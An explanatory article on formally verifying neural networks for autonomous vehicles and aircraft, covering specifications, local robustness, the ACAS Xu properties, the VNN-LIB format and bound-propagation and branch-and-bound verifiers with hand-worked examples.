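# Verifying neural networks before autonomous systems are released

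## The case for verifying a network before release

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a defined set. Engineers have long used formal verification on computer chips, cryptographic protocols and a few operating systems. Neural network verification adapts those methods to software whose behaviour is learned from data. Networks now recognise obstacles, steer cars and advise pilots. Before such a network is released, the manufacturer, and often an authority, must decide whether it is safe enough. Advocates of verification argue that this decision should take proofs about the network into account.

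### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the output might be a single steering angle. The network computes the output through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

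Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

An input of (1, 0) gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, and finally outputs of 4 and −9.

Everything this network does follows from its layout and its multipliers. In a real network, a training algorithm sets the multipliers, called weights, by adjusting them to reduce the error on a large collection of examples. Developers choose the data and the layout, so they influence the network's rules only indirectly, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observed in *DeepXplore*. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the same input always produces the same output. A network that kept learning after release would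 need a new proof after every change.

### Where the network sits

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving system as a chain. Sensors gather data, perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. A network can do any one of these jobs while ordinary code does the rest.

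The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which one network maps raw sensor data to driving commands. Tesla moved to it in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. The term has since broadened, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to systems that keep some internal structure but couple the learned parts around the final driving behaviour. The choice of design affects how much an engineer can specify. In a chain, an engineer can state a requirement at each interface, such as that a bounding box should enclose the whole pedestrian. A single opaque network has little between the input pixels and the steering angle that an engineer can state requirements about.

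A person supervises a semi-autonomous system. Tesla's supervised mode steers, brakes and chooses lanes all the way to the destination while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. In Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, a compact network suggests an altitude and the pilot decides whether to fly it. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, European Rotorcraft Forum, September 2025), the company picked this function as a trial because the stakes were low. Supervision protects people only if the supervisor has time to act. A pilot can think over an altitude for a minute, but a driver may have a second or less to correct a bad steering command, so a supervised steering network probably needs almost as much scrutiny as an unsupervised one.

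### Specifications and verdicts

A specification is a precise statement of required behaviour: a set of inputs, and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. Each checkable requirement within it is a property. For a network f, an input set X and a condition ψ, a property has the form

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern as assumption and guarantee, meaning that if certain things are true beforehand, certain others will be true afterwards. Many of the assumptions come from the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers intend the system, such as road type, weather and speed. For instance, in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) treat a simulated highway loop and a simulated urban arterial with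 tighter corners as two domains, and train separate steering networks for each. A domain is described in words, but X has to be a set of numbers, so somebody has to translate the description into numbers.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Its verdict is "proved", "violated" or "unknown", and "unknown" includes running out of time.

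Suppose both inputs to the small network above range from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that y₁ never falls below y₂. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so y₁ is at least zero and y₂ is at most zero. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. Now suppose the requirement is that y₁ never exceeds 5. The input (1, −1) gives y₁ = 6, so the verdict is "violated", with (1, −1) as the counterexample.

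A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it would always reach "proved" or "violated". Unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can report a dangerous network as proved safe, whereas a sound but incomplete one may fail to give an answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods, which approximate the network's behaviour, cope better with large networks than complete ones do. Developers of large networks therefore have a good reason to accept an incomplete verifier, provided it is sound.

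Local robustness is the most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). A network is locally robust at a given input if its output stays acceptable for all small changes to that input. The property is popular partly because it is easy to specify, requiring one example with a known right answer and a limit on the size of the change. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as a green one. A proof covering every single-pixel change would rule out that failure for that image, but the guarantee is narrow and would not extend to images of other traffic lights.

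### Verification, testing, validation and certification

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs and records what happens. In the small network, the inputs that push y₁ above 5 fill one corner of the square, less than 2 per cent of its area. Ten random tests would miss that corner about five times in six. More tests would soon find it because the network has only two inputs, but the smallest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues built has 7,056.

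Their experiment shows that a proof can cover conditions that tests miss. They rendered the same stretches of road from identical camera positions in clear conditions and in fog, at night and under low sun. They then blended each clear image with its degraded version at strengths from 0 (clear) to 1 (full disturbance). To calculate how far the steering could drift at any strength, they used bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through a network's layers to compute limits on its output. One network passed when they checked only the captured conditions, even though its worst case lay at an intermediate strength.

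They also compare the calculation with test driving. On the arterial, the calculation covers 133 camera positions and takes minutes on one graphics processor, whereas driving every combination of ten intensities at each position would take 10¹³³ runs. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. The bound treats each frame separately, so ten intensities could be tested by running just 1,330 images through the network. However, no finite set of images can cover every intensity between those ten settings. Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence of failures at these intermediate intensities as preliminary, and all of it comes from one simulator.

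Validation is the check that the requirement is the right one. A verifier could correctly prove that y₁ stays below 7 when the machinery breaks at 5. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a joint European and American aviation standard, still in preparation when they wrote, that keeps the two activities apart. Validation establishes that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, and verification establishes that the trained model meets them. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data that they hold back while tuning a model. That is a different thing.)

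Certification is a formal finding by an authority or assessor that a product meets the rules that apply to it. It can rest on many kinds of evidence and doesn't require proof. In June 2026, UN News (2026) reported on a new United Nations regulation that requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. Manufacturers have to support their case "through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". Research papers confuse the term's meaning by calling a network "certified" once a verifier has proved something about it, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang do. "Proved" is the better word in such cases because no authority has made a finding.

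### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Authorities have approved safety-critical software for decades, mostly without proofs, so readers may reasonably ask why networks need anything new. The established method, detailed in aviation standards, starts from written requirements. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run.

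For the most critical aircraft software, the measure of test coverage is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under it, the tests must show that every condition in a logical decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "A and B and C", four tests are enough, one with every condition true and three with a different condition false each time. Trying every combination would take eight. Hayhurst and Veerhusen write in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that if the tests show that all the intended functions work, and coverage analysis shows that the tests reached all the code, engineers can be more confident that the code contains no unintended functions. In a 1999 industry survey that they cite, 74 per cent of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. Even so, NASA asks for 100 per cent MC/DC in its safety-critical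 software.

The first difficulty is tracing each requirement to the part of the network that implements it. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) worked through the aviation software objectives one at a time. The code that runs a network is a simple series of additions and multiplications, and the weights determine its behaviour. Training sets those weights automatically and people cannot interpret them, so nobody can identify the ones that implement a given requirement. This remains a problem for more critical software, but Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that low-criticality software can still meet its objectives because the standard does not require such fine-grained tracing for it.

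Code coverage fails in a less obvious way, by becoming too easy to achieve. A neural network's code has hardly any branches, so almost any input runs all of it. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input reached 100 per cent code coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about neurons. Every neuron does some arithmetic on every input, so one test case exercises the whole network, but only in a weak sense. In the measurements by Pei and colleagues, a single input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons, counting a neuron as activated only when its output passed a set threshold.

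The natural fix is to count activated neurons instead of lines of code. Pei and colleagues introduced this measure, called neuron coverage, and used it to guide a search that found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network correctly chose left for an image, but chose right for a slightly darker copy and hit the guardrail. But assurance also requires knowing when testing has gone far enough, and neuron coverage has a poor record of indicating this. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, and reports that corner-case behaviour remained undiscovered even at full coverage.

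Applying MC/DC itself to a network does not help either. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) states that full coverage is trivial for networks that use the smooth tanh activation and intractable for ReLU networks. Tanh neurons have no branches to cover, while each ReLU neuron behaves like an if-statement, so the number of possible on-off combinations doubles with every neuron added.

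*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points to preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between the existing coverage measures and a network's performance or its resistance to adversarial attack. It also warns that a test set may activate many neurons simply because it shares the training set's biases. High coverage would then give no assurance, even with a better measure. Researchers are still working on better measures but have not agreed on one. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading candidate and found that it violates basic principles of coverage, including that adding tests should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter.

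### The argument in five premises

Without a usable coverage measure, a long list of passed tests does not show what the tests left out. A proof comes with an exact statement of the inputs it covers, which is the main attraction of verification for anyone who has to approve a release.

Some engineers would rather make the system safe by other means than verify the network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) treats networks as untrustworthy by definition and relies on the surrounding architecture to isolate their unsafe behaviour. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would concentrate proof on the tractable parts of a system and the interfaces between them, and keep large general-purpose models out of direct control. The case for verifying the network itself, and for using the result to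 help decide whether to accept it, depends on five premises.

1. Engineers can write the required behaviour precisely. This could fail because some requirements resist definition, and Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example.
2. A verifier can settle whether the network meets the specification. This could fail because the network is too large for the verifier to finish, a severe difficulty for foundation models in the judgement of Zheng and colleagues.
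3. A result about the network says something about the vehicle. This could fail because errors that look harmless one frame at a time build up in the closed loop, where network, vehicle and surroundings act together and each output changes the next input.
4. The result holds for the software and hardware that the manufacturer ships. This could fail because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues warn, developers train a network on powerful machines and then run it on constrained onboard computers, where its behaviour may differ slightly.
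5. Decision-makers can turn verdicts into a sensible release rule. This could fail because a pile of proofs, counterexamples and unknowns may not add up to an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A proof supports release only if all five premises hold. A counterexample depends on fewer of them, because an engineer can run that one input on the shipped computer and check the output without trusting the verifier. The output is still a reason for rejection only if the requirement was well chosen and the output can be linked to the vehicle's motion.

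## Writing the required behaviour in a form that can be checked

The first premise is that engineers can write the required behaviour precisely. Verifiers take it in the general form introduced earlier, here with X as the set of inputs and Y as the set of acceptable outputs of a network N:

for all x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

Most verifiers need the input and output sets to be defined by linear conditions, each of which compares a weighted sum of numbers with a limit. "The speed is at least 980 feet per second" and "the first score is lower than the second" qualify, but "the image contains a pedestrian" does not. The assumption that the required behaviour can be written this way is therefore much safer for a network that receives distances and speeds than for one that receives pixels.

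### Rules about physical quantities

The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are the oldest benchmark in the field. The system advises an aircraft (the ownship) how to turn when another (the intruder) comes close. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) covers an early prototype in which 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table.

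Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the angle from the ownship's heading to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ), and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers reduced the time to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds, so there are 45 networks. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

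Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| | Requirement | Networks checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, unknown on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all |
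| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but slower than the ownship, the advice is not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on all |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unknown |
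| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | If the last advice was weak right and an intruder is nearby, the advice is strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is clear of conflict (on a different network from property 6) | 1 | Proved |

In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, property 3 reads:

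X: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

Y: the clear-of-conflict score is not the lowest of the five

The verifier proved this on all 42 networks, but the rule covers a band of distances only 300 feet deep and accepts any turn in either direction. It also covers only head-on intruders whose heading is just below π. Angles run from −π to π, so a heading of −3.13 describes almost the same encounter as 3.13, but it falls outside X. At the speeds the rule covers, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. In that time even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. The proof shows that the networks respond to an oncoming aircraft, which is weaker than showing that their advice prevents a collision.

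The two properties were violated for different reasons. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the property itself. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. This later proved to be acceptable. For property 8, the counterexample showed that a network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

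ACAS Xu suits this treatment because it receives the intruder's position directly and so bypasses the problem of perception, as Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS*. Other networks that work from sensor readings allow similar rules. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest between verifiers, for which Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be checked on these networks are if-then rules, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range if the readings lie in certain ranges.

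### Local robustness

When nobody can write a rule of that kind, engineers usually fall back on local robustness. For an input x₀ with a known right answer, the property is

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, N(x) gives the same answer as N(x₀).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. With ε = 0.01, every pixel may change by up to 0.01 at the same time. If the output is a quantity such as a steering angle, it must instead change by no more than a second limit, δ.

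Robustness is a weak requirement because it doesn't depend on the network's task. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead is perfectly robust. The engineer also has to choose ε, and no single value suits every input. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. It stayed robust at three of them up to ε = 0.1, the largest value they tried, and failed at the other two at 0.05.

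An early industrial study shows how much depends on this choice. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, a team from Imperial College London and Boeing, analysed two systems that Boeing had developed. The first labels an obstacle in a camera image as a vehicle, a person or something new. They took 20 images that it labelled correctly and allowed the verifier two hours for each:

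| ε | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and on that scale one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. If Boeing's classifier used that scale, every successful proof covers changes too small for an 8-bit image to record. The classifier also had an overall error rate of 30 per cent, and robustness proofs that start from correctly classified images do not cover those errors.

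The second system helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It takes eight numbers (the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle), estimates the probability of a collision, and triggers another approach if that probability is too high. The verifier settled every query in under a second. The network was robust in all 50 safe situations at every ε up to 1.5. Of the 50 situations that ended in a collision, it was robust in 48 at small values of ε and in 45 at 1.5.

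The failures are dangerous because a wrong answer means continuing an unsafe landing. However, Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the larger changes sometimes make landing safe, so the network may be right to change its answer. They found the most failures when they varied only the other vehicle's speed, and a slower vehicle may not arrive in time to collide. Local robustness assumes that the right answer is the same throughout the region. That is reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph, but much less so for a large change in another vehicle's speed.

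Local robustness also leaves most inputs uncovered. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the regions verifiers could prove robust around reference images were too small to contain the test images. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) met the same limit in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, when they used 385 photographs to train a small robot to follow a LEGO road. They concluded that, except on simple problems such as ACAS Xu, engineers can usually verify a network only around the images they have, which gives no real guarantee for unseen ones.

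### Changes with a physical meaning

Enlarging ε does not help with cameras. Nightfall changes almost every pixel by a large amount. Ghalan and colleagues observe that a pixel range wide enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can produce. Random black and white speckle is one example. A verifier may well find a counterexample among these images, but an engineer would learn nothing about night driving from it.

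The alternative is to describe the change itself. Multiplying every pixel by one number b, with b between 0.8 and 1.2, gives a set of images that differ only in brightness. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses brightness ranges of 80–120, 60–140 and 50–150 per cent, along with several degrees of the vertical blur that a moving camera produces. Ghalan and colleagues define their blends of clear and degraded images in a similar way:

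x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The set X is now a line between two images, so the verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands of independent pixels.

Ghalan and colleagues tried two other sources of degraded images before settling on the simulator. A standard formula for fog reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A collection of real photographs paired each bad-weather view with a clear one, but the two came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed along with the weather. They also dropped rain, because the simulator generates it partly at random.

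Blends of a clear image and a foggy one may not resemble real fog. In an even blend, a distant car is half visible, whereas real fog of moderate density might still hide it completely. A proof that covers every blend applies to real fog only to the extent that the blends resemble it.

### Rules that relate several runs

Some requirements compare one output with another. For example, a component's predicted remaining life should not go up if its condition gets worse. This is monotonicity, which in the simplest case requires N(x) ≤ N(x′) for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′. Equivalence requires a compressed network to give nearly the same outputs as the original. Global robustness extends local robustness from inputs near a reference image to every pair of inputs that are close to each other.

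Computer scientists call rules of this type hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) shows how to check them with existing verifiers. The engineer combines two copies of the network with a small auxiliary network that generates the paired inputs and another that compares the outputs, then checks the combination as one large network. This takes a lot of computation because the number of neurons doubles and the check is no longer restricted to a small region of inputs. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

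These rules are also easy to get wrong. Taken literally, global robustness forbids a classifier from ever changing its answer, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that allows the answer to change near such boundaries.

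### Why perception is the hardest case

None of these forms captures what a pedestrian detector is supposed to do. Girard-Satabin and colleagues state the requirement that, for any image containing pedestrians, whatever the weather or camera angle, the system detects and avoids all of them. To write this as a property, an engineer has to define X as the set of all images containing pedestrians, along with the pedestrians' locations. Nobody has such a definition, and anyone who could extract that information from an image without mistakes would already have a working detector.

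Breaking the concept into parts does not help. If an engineer defines a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, each of those parts also needs a definition in terms of pixels, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out. The set of realistic images is just as hard to define. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few grids look like anything. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, specifications in practice usually approximate the inputs a network will meet by small regions around its training examples. Checking such a specification again means checking local robustness.

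The most promising way out is to specify the scene rather than the image. A simulator g turns a list of settings s, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, into an image g(s). The property becomes

for all s in S, the output N(g(s)) is correct for the scene s.

Because the settings include the pedestrians' positions, the right answer is known for every scene. But the verifier has to analyse g as well as N, which is difficult when g is a full driving simulator, because that is an enormous program. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the simulator with a decoder, a function that maps a few meaningful settings to an image, and applies this to a network that estimates the distance to a lane marker. One of the contest benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe does something similar for an aircraft taxiing by camera. One network generates the camera image, and a second uses it to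 steer the aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Camera movement can therefore be expressed as a range of positions and headings.

All these proofs cover only the images that the simulator or decoder can produce. If it never generates an image of a person pushing a bicycle, the property does not cover that case. So for perception the first premise holds only relative to a model of the world, and somebody has to show separately that the model is good enough.

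### From an operational design domain to input sets

Even with physical inputs, somebody has to decide which values belong in X. The natural source is the operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define one for the learned component and to trace its parameters back to the operating conditions of the whole system. EASA does not prescribe a method, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The developer describes what the system is for and who uses it, lists the conditions in which it will operate, and breaks down the system's functions until the network's task is clear. The developer then gives each parameter that matters to the network a range and a distribution, and uses these parameters to choose the network's inputs. The team tried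 the method on a collision-avoidance system that, like ACAS Xu, uses networks to compress its tables.

A proof uses only the ranges, which can be too narrow or too wide. If X is too small, it omits conditions the vehicle will meet. In Ghalan and colleagues' study of an arterial road, "fog, night and low sun" became three lines between images at each of 133 camera positions, or 399 lines in all. None of these lines includes fog at night or the view from a point between two camera positions.

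If X is too large, the verifier may report violations that could never happen. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. Checking the two values separately is exact, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of such inputs. Engineers therefore tend to allow the whole range from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. A proof over this larger set still holds for the real inputs, but a counterexample at 0.97 is useless and can hide the fact that the network meets the requirement for all real inputs. Developers who want no reported violations thus have a reason to shrink X, which an assessor should bear in mind.

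### The VNN-LIB format

The specification also has to be written in a language that everyone interprets the same way. Since 2021 the contest has used VNN-LIB, a text format for specifications, with the network stored in a separate file. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. To check that y₁ never exceeds 5 in the small network from the first section, an engineer writes down the ranges of the two inputs and then asserts that y₁ is greater than 5. If no input satisfies all of these conditions, the property is true. The engineer has to negate the requirement by hand, and a mistake can make the verifier check the wrong property. The files are also hard to proofread. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image.

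Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four serious shortcomings of version 1.0:

- It had no formal grammar, and verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants.
- It did not define the exact mathematical question that a file poses.
- Engineers had no way to state what type of number the verifier should assume.
- A file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output.

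To get around the last limit, engineers merged several networks into one before verification, so they verified a different file from the one they would ship. In the taxiing benchmark, the acceptable steering output depends on the aircraft's position. The format could compare the inputs with the output only after the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output.

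Version 2.0 fixes much of this. A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can set conditions on values inside a network. The keyword "equal-to" declares a second copy of the same network, which is needed to express monotonicity and global robustness. "Isomorphic-to" declares a network with the same layout but different weights, so an engineer can compare versions before and after retraining. Each file must also state its number type. Choosing "real" allows the verifier to ignore rounding, and records that the result may not hold for the arithmetic of the actual computer. Roy and colleagues defined the meaning of every query mathematically and used the proof assistant Agda to check that the definitions are consistent.

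The new format has been adopted quickly. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest came with a 2.0 version, and the verifiers could handle most of them. The format still offers only basic arithmetic, so a rule involving a sine or cosine has to go into the network itself. It also doesn't solve the pedestrian problem, because the definition needed there is still missing.

### Proofs against a poor specification

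A proof against a poor specification can do more harm than no proof, because it looks like evidence of safety. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system, which concern objects and distances rather than pixels. Johnson (2025), one of the contest's organisers, asks in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* whether a decade of progress has so far been useful.

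The ACAS Xu properties only partly support the common claim that writing a requirement down exposes its gaps. Property 2 was too strict, and the 35 violations it produced led to the discovery that the rule was wrong. Violations do not reveal that a rule is too lenient. Property 3 covers only one side of a head-on approach, yet the verifier returned 42 proofs that it held. Finding that gap requires someone to read the inequalities and think about what they leave out.

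Still, an outsider can read these properties, unlike a requirement that exists only in the designers' heads or in the choice of test cases. An assessor can also look for lenient rules with little effort by inventing a bad network and seeing which properties it passes. If every network always advised a strong left turn, properties 3 and 4 would still hold for all of them, but property 5, which requires a strong right, would fail. An assessor could try this on any set of properties before running a verifier. If an obviously dangerous network passes every property, the specification needs more work.

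## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

The second premise is that a verifier can settle whether a network meets its specification. This is now largely true for small networks, where problems that took days in 2017 take seconds, but mostly false for large camera networks. The difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many neurons can switch between on and off as the input varies within the input set.

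### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 3

Suppose that y is a steering correction in degrees and must never exceed 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation records only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can reach. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. Similarly, x₁ − x₂ + 3 lies between 1 and 5, and so does h₂. The output is largest when h₁ is high and h₂ is low, which gives y ≤ 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, but it doesn't refute it either, because no input produces an output of 4. That output would need both h₁ = 2, which requires x₁ = 1, and h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ = −1. The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₁.

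A linear relaxation does keep that record, because it describes each neuron by a formula in the inputs. The ReLU in h₂ never receives a negative number, so h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂ + 3. The ReLU in h₁ bends at zero, but between −2 and 2 it never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1. Putting both into the output gives

y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − (x₁ − x₂ + 3) + 3 = −½x₁ + 1½x₂ + 1.

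The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5. The true output at that point is 2, and the difference of 1 comes entirely from h₁, which is 0 there while the straight line is at 1.

So the verifier splits on h₁ and checks its two cases separately. If x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the output simplifies to y = 2x₂, which is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 2. Every input falls under at least one of these cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the verifier returns "proved".

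### Bound propagation

The interval and straight-line steps are both forms of bound propagation, and they extend to networks of any size. If a ReLU receives a number a between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the upper line is

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l).

A neuron that counts negatively towards the output needs a lower line instead. Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 is valid, because ReLU(a) ≥ αa. A neuron is stable if a cannot change sign within the input set. It is then always on, like h₂, or always off, and needs no approximation. For a ReLU network, all the imprecision of the straight-line method comes from unstable neurons.

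CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Setting each input to the appropriate end of its range then gives the worst value of the resulting expression. CROWN needs l and u for every neuron to draw the lines, so it has to bound the earlier layers first. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

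Other verifiers pass a geometric shape through the network. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, a layer's weights transform a zonotope exactly, but each activation function needs a linear approximation plus an allowance for the approximation error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes to compare two runs of a network. On the worked example, the standard zonotope method gives an upper bound of 3, the same as the straight lines give.

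All these methods are sound but incomplete. Their errors build up with depth because loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges for the next, which makes more neurons unstable and their lines less accurate. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such techniques "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but that they work well in practice.

They are also fast, because most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well. The limit is then memory, because standard implementations keep all the weights and line coefficients on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* spreads them over several processors, using techniques adapted from the training of large models. This makes room for a larger network but doesn't tighten the bounds.

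### Branch and bound

The last step of the worked example, the split, is what turns an incomplete method into a complete one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the procedure, known as branch and bound:

1. Put the original problem on a list.
2. Take a problem off the list and compute a bound on the margin by which the network meets the property.
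3. If the margin is positive, this problem is proved. If not, choose an unstable neuron and add two new problems to the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Repeat until the list is empty, at which point the original property is proved.

The procedure must end because a network has a finite number of neurons. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is an ordinary linear function on that part of the input set and nothing is left to approximate. If the property still fails there, the failure is real. For this to work the bounds have to take each split into account, and β-CROWN is the method that builds this information into bound propagation. (The hand-worked proof could ignore it, since both formulas stayed below 2.5 on the whole square.)

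On the small image classifiers that Ren and colleagues studied, a typical search took 163 to 2,535 subproblems, depending on the network. They noticed that splitting nearly always improves the margin. On four of their five networks, the margin never got worse along at least 97 per cent of the paths through the search. A verifier can therefore fix several neurons at once and then use binary search to find the point on the path where the proof first succeeds. Over 500 problems, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

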